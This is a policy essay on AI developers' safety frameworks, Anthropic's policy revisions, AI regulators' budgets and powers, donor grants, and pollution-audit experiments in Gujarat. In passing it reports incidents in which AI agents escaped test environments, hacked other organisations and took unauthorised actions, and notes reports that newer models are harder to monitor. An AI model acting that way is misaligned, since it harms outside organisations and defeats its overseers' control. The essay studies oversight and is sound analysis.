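Every company promised oversight and updates, which are easy to promise. Fewer promised to halt development or to test models at full strength. Weak testing can undermine the rest of a framework, because a model may appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. METR's method also makes the companies look somewhat better than they should, because it records whether an element is present but not how firm or detailed the wording is.

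### Safety cases

A developer can use a threshold to decide when it needs more protection, but not to judge whether that protection is good enough. To judge that, some developers have adopted the *safety case* from aviation and nuclear engineering. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with one main claim divided into smaller claims that are each supported by evidence.

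A developer might claim that releasing a model won't make a biological attack by a novice significantly more likely. It might argue that its filters catch nearly all dangerous requests, that attackers can't reliably get around the filters, and that thieves can't steal the weights. The evidence could be a test on 10,000 requests, a contest that paid outsiders to beat the filters, and a security audit. A sceptical reader can challenge the weakest part. If the contest lasted only three days, there is little support for the claim that attackers can't reliably get around the filters, so the main claim fails too.

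Anthropic moved towards this method in October 2024. Until then, its policy relied on tests chosen in advance, which the company came to think could miss new risks or be too strict. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced these tests with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds.

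The policy later required another such case, on the risk of misalignment, for any model able to do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do that job, but admitted that this was getting harder to say with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later it rewrote its policy and dropped the requirement. It now recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety when their models reach the threshold for automated research, but doesn't commit to making one if other developers don't.

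The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) found that few developers used safety cases and that experts disagreed about whether they suit general-purpose AI. One difficulty is that nobody outside the company has to accept the argument in a safety case. The company can keep revising it until its own executives find it convincing, whereas a model either passes or fails a fixed test. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer third parties to decide.

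### How frameworks entered the law

METR hoped from the start that voluntary policies would give regulators something to build on, but warned that they were no substitute for regulation. Later laws reuse many parts of these policies. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can use to show the AI Office that they comply with the AI Act, asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, explain how they set their thresholds, and follow the framework. New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks from January 2027.

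SB 53 makes a company's promises legally binding but lets the company choose what to promise, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Anthropic now meets its legal obligations through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying, calls this document weaker than the main policy and complains that it contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company.

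The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A first violation of the RAISE Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. At that rate, about eight minutes of revenue would cover the maximum fine. Anthropic would probably worry more about bad publicity and the cost of a legal dispute.

### Whether companies did what they wrote

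The best broad evidence comes from studies that Bengio and colleagues collected. The OECD analysed 20 organisations that had reported on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme. Most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes. A company could, for example, describe a filter in detail without finding out how many dangerous answers got past it.

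Other research similarly found that even leading companies with formal frameworks often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. When something went wrong, nobody necessarily checked which written safeguard should have prevented it. Companies' evaluation reports also left out details that readers needed to interpret the results.

One study in the update found that companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, scoring best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Yet 11 of the 12 frameworks promise weight security. Part of the gap may come from secrecy, because companies have good reason to hide how they guard their weights, while anyone can look for a watermark. The study also scored a different set of promises from those in the frameworks. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a company's weights are secure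 because its framework covers weight security.

Anthropic has published a review of its own compliance. In October 2024 it reported four lapses in the first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It changed some test tasks without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- Tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for.

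Anthropic judged that none of these posed more than minimal risk, and it deserves credit for disclosing them. It began tracking the missing techniques, but it dealt with the other three mostly by changing the policy, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. Some of these changes were sensible, since rushed tests can be poor, but a company that rewrites the rules it misses can keep a good compliance record without improving its practice.

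Anthropic has also kept some of its promises. It confirmed in NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* that by March 2025 it had set up the executive risk council and in-house security team it had promised. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of at least matching the hundreds of outsiders in its paid contests at finding ways around its weapons filters. Anthropic judged the result itself, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached the goal in October, almost three months early, using an automated system.

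### Safeguards added in May 2025

The strongest example of a framework changing a decision is Anthropic's move to stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, a model that had crossed the relevant threshold needed these safeguards before deployment. Anthropic activated them for the first time that month, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers. The company says it built increasingly accurate filters to comply.

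A plan from October 2024 supports this. In it, Anthropic described the filters seven months before using them, so it didn't invent the policy's role afterwards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added safeguards against biological weapons that year. All three had frameworks, so there is no similar company without one to compare them with, and fear of blame for an attack might have led them to do much the same. But having a plan probably made the work faster and harder to postpone.

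Anthropic loosened the same standard just as it came into force. A revision dated 14 May 2025 removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model's weights, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting round the filters, and that theft by a few employees would add little. The argument is reasonable, but loosening the standard at that point made it easier for Anthropic to comply.

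### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its original policy implied that the company would pause training if its models outgrew its ability to meet its own safety requirements, according to wording quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0 removed this commitment. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR had thanked in 2023 for helping to frame the idea, led the rewrite.

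Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments or rivals to act. Some of the protections needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, for instance, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also expected less careful developers to set the pace if it paused while others continued. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

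In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund started out critical and became more favourable. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and pointed out that the old policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor didn't match them. They also saw a perverse incentive in the old policy, because a company has a strong reason to find that it hasn't met a threshold if declaring it met would force the company to stop work. In place of the pause commitment, Anthropic promised public safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which METR has reviewed. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

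Other readers saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some outsiders now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund accept that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

METR's original proposal had allowed for something like this. A developer could continue if it thought its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else. But it had to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own development was no longer safe. Anthropic could use its risk reports to make that disclosure, if it were ever willing to do so publicly.

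### A threshold declared met

The new policy soon faced a serious test. Its threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI itself. The doubling is a demanding standard. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

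Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the unredacted version, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the policy's example, that would mean a gain of about 76 times instead of 81, a difference that is probably too small for anyone to measure. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold in April and July. The July version made clear that a steady overall pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

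On 10 November, Anthropic changed one paragraph of a securities filing to declare that the threshold had been met. Zinner found no separate statement on the company's news or policy pages, and Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

Under the policy, Anthropic must now log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. It must also pursue ambitious security research, systematically assess its models' alignment, and publish its progress for outside review. These tasks are substantial, but none requires Anthropic to slow down. It must delay development only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

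Before February, Anthropic had used the same doubling of progress to define its highest research threshold. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to add safeguards beyond ASL-3, or pause if it couldn't. So Anthropic withdrew the pause less than nine months before it would have mattered most. This is the clearest sign of a company weakening its framework as the framework began to constrain it. But the perverse incentive that Williams and Freund describe counts against this reading, because Anthropic might never have declared the threshold met if doing so had meant pausing.

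### Slowdowns outside the frameworks

Developers slowed down in 2026, mostly in response to incidents. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorised actions* (2026). The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs. The reassignment changed more people's daily work than most threshold decisions have. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", which is roughly what frameworks were meant to provide.

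At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came 20 days after the company declared the threshold met, so the framework may have been one reason the company considered a delay. But Amodei presented the steps as voluntary, and the company could have taken them without any framework.

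### Something to enforce, or a substitute for action

The case for published commitments is that outsiders can hold a company to them. METR could test Anthropic's claim about acceleration only because the policy defined a doubling, and critics could accuse the company of abandoning a commitment to pause only because it had made one. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. California law now requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish.

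*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that good practices spread through competition. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This fits the early spread of frameworks, although Amodei runs Anthropic and is not a neutral source.

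One objection to safety frameworks is that a company can satisfy its critics with a document and then change it. thezvi reads Anthropic's current policy as a plan that the company can revise whenever it likes, which leaves readers to trust its intentions. Frameworks also haven't ensured that developers use the safety methods they already have. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

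Both sides are right, but about different safeguards. Anthropic built filters against biological weapons at what it calls reasonable cost, and has kept them. It dropped its commitment to pause, which could have made it fall behind the other leading developers. A framework therefore seems able to speed up work that a company can afford and is already inclined to do. Measures that could set a company back against its competitors probably need a law that binds those competitors too.

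A donor could still get more out of the existing frameworks by paying someone to compare each new version with the last and check what the company actually did. That person could point to the company's legal duty under SB 53, but a breach has no consequences until somebody notices it.

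## How AI regulators and government testing bodies use money and outside help

Governments could pay people to check what developers actually do, and three public bodies already do part of this work. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act against developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models but have no power over the companies that make them. By October 2026 the US government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but nearly all of its record predates the change.

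The three differ so much in money and power that comparing them gives a rough idea of which matters more.

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | €46.5 million (about $55 million), reported in 2025 | About £66 million a year (about $88 million) | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| Staff | Over 140, with about 40 in the AI safety unit | About 250 in August 2025; over 100 technical staff by March 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's |
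| Powers over developers | Can demand documents and model access, require changes and seek fines | None | None |
| Access to models | Voluntary until August 2026, compulsory since | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Publication | Confirms that it sent requests, but not what companies answered | Research and a report on trends | No model assessments since June 2026 |
| Influence so far | Answers from developers; no formal investigation by 6 December 2026 | Developers list flaws it found in their own reports | Little say in the June 2026 export decisions |

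Press reports differ on how much more funding AISI has than CAISI because they count CAISI's funding differently. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) counts only the $10 million that Congress provides each year and puts the ratio at about eight. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund and puts the ratio at almost six. Both ratios are compatible with the annual budget of about £66 million that Mint reports for AISI.

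The EU figure is harder to compare. It may not cover a single year, and the AI Office also promotes robotics and innovation, so only part of its money goes to overseeing developers.

### Why the EU AI Office hires slowly

The AI Office's safety unit, which deals with the most capable models, had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An earlier official figure, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), was "over 40" out of more than 140 staff, mostly with technical backgrounds. Some people may have left, or the two counts may treat temporary staff differently. By either count, the unit had about as many people as METR.

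It and the unit for regulation and compliance together employed 71 people that summer, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The office has struggled to grow. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. The following year it still reported only "more than 140". In late 2024 it advertised for a lead scientific adviser to direct its testing of models. Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still unfilled in May, less than three months before the rules for general-purpose models took effect. By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, to the post.

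Pay is one reason the EU AI Office struggles to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that recent job advertisements offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, which raises their take-home pay, but the highest of these salaries is less than half the lowest in METR's 2026 advertisement. Rigid pay scales also leave managers little room to raise an offer.

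The hiring procedure takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Recruits must be EU citizens, which rules out many specialists, and many of the Europeans who qualify have moved to the United States or prefer to work in London or Paris. Officials also feel pressure to balance 27 nationalities, though an expert on EU staffing told Transformer he doubted any formal rule required it. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025.

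Transformer has financial ties to the donors in this story, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder and its publisher takes money from the Future of Life Institute, whose staff Transformer quotes on EU hiring. But official documents support its account. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts in 2027. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a standard test. Their forms go into a database that managers search when a post becomes vacant. Successful applicants get a one-year contract, renewable for up to six years in total. The Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment if the 2027 budget falls short.

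A specialist with an offer from Anthropic would need a strong commitment to public service to wait through this hiring process. Even if the Commission filled all 40 posts and nobody left, the two units would have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200. A larger budget would pay for more posts, but under these hiring rules it would do little to fill them faster.

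### Paid consortia

The AI Office therefore buys some of the expertise that it can't hire. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender for technical help worth about €9 million, divided into six lots. Five of them cover particular risks, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists their values:

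- €2 million for cyberattacks
- €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- €1.8 million for loss of control
- €1.2 million for harmful manipulation
- €1.2 million for wider effects on society

Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the danger becomes serious. They then build tests that only the Commission can use, according to AuftragSelect's *Artificial intelligence act*. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them, but it also stops other researchers from checking how good they are.

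FAR.AI leads the CBRN consortium. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it will also try to break models' safeguards and regularly brief the Commission on new models and incidents. The other members include SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work* (2026) describes the contract lot on wider social effects.

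Under these contracts, the public body chooses the subject and pays for the work. The contracts can give the AI Office tests within months, but its staff still have to understand the results well enough to defend them against a developer's lawyers and engineers. If they can't, the office is relying on contractors for expertise it needs in-house.

### The first information requests

Until August 2026, the AI Office relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, but had not obtained access. AISI had already tested Mythos.

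The EU AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three, which the office can use in turn. It can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market.

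The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a developer with revenue of $65 billion, Anthropic's annualized rate in August, the maximum fine would be $1.95 billion, almost 2,000 times New York's maximum for a first violation of the RAISE Act.

Within a month, the AI Office had used its power to demand information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the requests in an interview published on 26 August. She also posted about them online that weekend, which may explain the later date.

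The European Commission required developers of some of the most advanced AI models to explain how they protect the models from theft and monitor their use after release. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they take outside safety recommendations into account. It sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies.

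The questions about evaluators matter most to safety funders. A developer that ignored METR's advice in 2025 had to answer only to METR and its readers. Now a regulator that can impose large fines can ask why the developer ignored such advice. A full answer from OpenAI, for example, could cover the eight recommendations on gpt-oss that it didn't implement. Donor-funded evaluations could therefore gain influence over developers even if the evaluators get no new powers.

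The companies replied, and the AI Office began analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen said the office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies told the Commission about the first incidents before making them public, so the reporting duty had worked at least in part.

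In its new questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its safety practices in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. It was still assessing them on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The case might be hard to win, because the AI Act exempts some research activity and the agents escaped during internal tests,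 but Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk.

No public evidence yet links the requests to a change in how either company tests or releases models, though only four months have passed. When the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

Uuk also summarises an open letter from three campaign groups and several researchers, who want the Commission to proceed to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They point out that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations. To check a claim about test results, the AI Office would have to rerun the tests, which requires technical staff it has struggled to hire.

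### Why developers let the UK institute in

AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by March 2026 and had access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT (2026), its parent government department. No UK law requires the developers to cooperate.

The founders of the UK AI Security Institute freed it from many civil service rules, so it can pay more than ordinary government posts do and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical roles. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Developers probably find it easier to trust testers who have worked on similar models, and they learn about flaws without paying a contractor. They may also see cooperation as an easy way to discourage a stricter law.

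AISI also spends money on computing power. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If a model can break into a test network in one attempt out of 50, a tester who can afford only ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success and may conclude that the model can't do it. With 200 attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls to about 2%.

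The best public evidence of AISI's effect on developers comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer. The companies therefore considered these findings serious enough to disclose, but Transformer doesn't report which vulnerabilities they fixed or whether either company delayed a release.

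Neither card lists a vulnerability found by CAISI. That may understate CAISI's contribution, because its agreements with developers allow for testing in classified settings.

AISI also has influence inside government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and Leung advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. If AISI's staff found something alarming in a model, they would know which officials to tell. But AISI couldn't stop the model's release, and a developer that disliked the findings could refuse to share its next model.

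### How the US government bypassed CAISI

CAISI has far less money but a strong technical reputation. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI. CAISI says it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that it could measure what the underlying model could do. AISI's total of 30 counts models, not evaluations, so the two totals aren't comparable.

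CAISI can hire faster than the AI Office. It advertised the job *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* under a special authority that lets it recruit directly because of a "severe shortage of candidates". But if each employee cost $250,000 a year with overheads, its $10 million would pay for only 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The administration also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI had apparently tested one of the blocked models days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, had received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer reported that the decision came out of a struggle between people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and the former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI's evaluations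 seem to have had little effect.

In April the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. Fall replaced him and resigned after three months (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). The Commerce Department gave no reason (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*). Raman, who runs the institute that contains CAISI, took over as acting director and was still doing both jobs in November.

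In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may respect the centre's work, or it may prefer voluntary testing to regulation.

In October the White House planned to bring three of CAISI's senior officials under its direct supervision. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made the move necessary, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The White House might listen more to officials it supervises directly. But critics told the Associated Press that it might also soften or suppress findings the industry disliked, and with publication stopped, outsiders would find this hard to detect.

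### Whether money or authority was the limit

More money would probably not have changed the June decisions. CAISI had the staff to test the model and seems to have done so in time, but the people making the decisions did not have to use its findings. CAISI could have run better tests if Congress had given it a budget the size of AISI's in January, but it could still have been left out of the meeting.

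CAISI lacked standing within its own government, even though the Commerce Department had enough legal power over developers to take two of the world's most advanced models off the market. AISI has no such power, but its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. A reliable route to decision-makers may therefore matter more to a testing body than the power to compel companies.

Money could still have helped indirectly. AISI's large budget let it hire well and produce useful results for several years, which probably helped it earn its standing. CAISI might have built similar standing with £66 million a year. But its staff already had some of the strongest technical reputations in Washington, and the White House removed a well-respected director anyway. Comparing three bodies under three very different governments can't show how much of the difference comes from budgets and how much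 from politics.

The AI Office has more legal power than the other two bodies and has had a right to see models since August, but it lacks people who can judge what developers send. Its hiring rules prevent it from hiring quickly even when it has the money. In May the office had a legal problem with access, but by December its main limit was this lack of expertise.

A bill in the US Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the extra money to let the centre do "a little bit more" of what it already does. The legal status may matter more than the money, because a future administration would find it harder to sideline the centre and specialists might be more willing to join. But even with CAISI's duties set out in law, the president's advisers could ignore its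 reports unless the law also required them to consider its findings before blocking or approving a model.

### What donors paid for, and what came of it

Founders Pledge argues that all three bodies need outside experts to do their jobs. In the first half of 2026, it spent more than $1 million on five grants intended to strengthen them or the groups around them.

Two of the grants paid for manipulation tests for the AI Office. FAR.AI, a subcontractor in the consortium on manipulation, received $500,000 towards the consortium's work. Apart Research, a nonprofit that organises short research projects, received $200,000 for a sprint team within a six-month task force. Both grants were meant to give the AI Office usable tests or metrics before its powers took effect on 2 August.

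No public evidence shows that the AI Office received these tests on time or has used them. None of the reported questions to developers concerned manipulation. This is weak evidence of failure, because the Commission keeps its tests secret and the office could be using them without saying so. The office could reasonably publish when it received each test and how many models it had run the test on, without revealing any test questions.

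The two grants total $700,000, about half the value of the Commission's own contract for work on manipulation. Donors may have made the work faster or better than the contract allowed. They may also have covered costs that the Commission should have paid, in which case its next tender could again offer too little.

A third grant, of $63,000, went to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 researchers. It has built a standard format for recording test results and test conditions, because the same model can score differently on the same test under different conditions. Founders Pledge says that CAISI has adopted the format. This is the clearest claim that a public body used something from a group Founders Pledge supports, but Founders Pledge is the only source for it, and its description of the grant presents the adoption as already complete. The money was for the next stage, a public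 website where people can compare results.

CAISI's silence since June also makes the format less useful. CAISI staff can still use the format to compare their own test results across models, but other researchers can't compare their results with assessments that CAISI isn't allowed to publish.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for opinion polls and media work to defend the UK's AI safety policy, including AISI. Founders Pledge believed that the government's support for the institute had weakened. The grant equals about 0.1% of AISI's annual budget, so it would be a bargain if it even slightly reduced the risk of closure. Any such effect is very hard to demonstrate because, although AISI survived 2026, it might well have done so without the campaign.

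The remaining $301,600 went to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that coordinates about 130 organisations working on AI and biosecurity. That grant supports the groups around public bodies more than the public bodies themselves.

### Help and dependence

The main argument for this kind of help is speed. A charity can pay a team to build a test in the spring, while the AI Office's next 40 staff won't start until 2027 at the earliest. Outside groups also test models from several companies, so they can tell a regulator what is normal. If the AI Office waited until it could do everything itself, developers would release several generations of models before anyone checked their answers.

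There is fairly weak evidence in the EU that private donors set a regulator's priorities, which is one objection to outside funding. The Commission had chosen manipulation as one of its five risks before Founders Pledge paid for the tests, so the donors were supporting an existing public priority. But a charity's choices can still change which rules the AI Office can enforce. If donors fund manipulation tests generously and ignore weight security, the office may pursue developers over manipulation simply because it has the tools to do so.

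Dependence on a few outside groups seems a more serious problem. SecureBio helps build the Commission's biological tests and also reviews part of Anthropic's risk report. Doing both makes SecureBio better informed, but Anthropic controls its access, which gives SecureBio a reason to be lenient. The Commission could reduce the problem by having its own staff, or a group with no such ties, rerun any test it plans to base a fine on.

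AISI has closer financial links to the companies it tests. Several help fund its Alignment Project, and OpenAI's contribution alone is equivalent to about 8% of the institute's annual budget. The money pays for research grants, not testers' salaries, so a company can't punish a harsh evaluation by cutting the testing budget. However, by withdrawing its contribution, it could leave the institute unable to afford the research programme.

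Paying for political campaigns to defend a public body carries a different risk. If AISI's survival came to depend on campaigns funded by donors who worry about AI, opponents could portray its findings as the donors' views, even if its testers had never met the donors. That would damage AISI's standing with ministers, which it relies on because it has no legal powers. Such a campaign is safest when it names its funders and AISI has no part in planning it.

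## Who pays auditors and inspectors, and what the experiments found

Who pays an inspector can affect what she reports and how critics receive it. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where four economists ran two experiments with the state's pollution regulator. One changed how factories' auditors were chosen and paid, and the other doubled the number of government inspections. Only the auditing change clearly reduced pollution.

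### Auditors who depended on the factory

Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hires a private firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants and send a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules limit an audit team to 15 plants a year, bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allow the Board to decertify firms that file false reports.

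*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that these rules achieved very little. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from a boiler chimney. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% were over it. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to pick one that passes without looking unusual, and the auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the engineers found only 19%.

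The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system that ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *backchecks*.
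- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

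About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system had also cut their pollution, to an average of 0.21 standard deviations below that of plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Part of the estimate depends on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system, and it drops to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings.

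The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, which makes sense given how the Board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases for violations of up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% for those over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to cut pollution than minor offenders.

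The plants received all the changes as one package, so this experiment does not prove that independent payment by itself makes auditors honest. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. A plant that still chooses its auditor can shop for a lenient one, even if a central pool pays. An auditor who earns more can keep the extra money without doing better work if nobody checks the readings.

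Only the accuracy bonus started later than the rest. Pollution reported at the treated plants had been falling, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests that auditors became more honest. That evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers didn't randomize who could earn the bonus.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits. They warn that the effect might fade after two years if the engineers doing the backchecks began colluding with the auditors.

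### Why twice as many inspections changed so little

The same economists ran the inspection experiment, with 960 plants, alongside the audit experiment. They gave the Board enough resources to inspect half of these plants at least as often as the rules required (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The Board had to spread the extra visits at random. Without the added resources, it inspected 44% of plants less than once a year.

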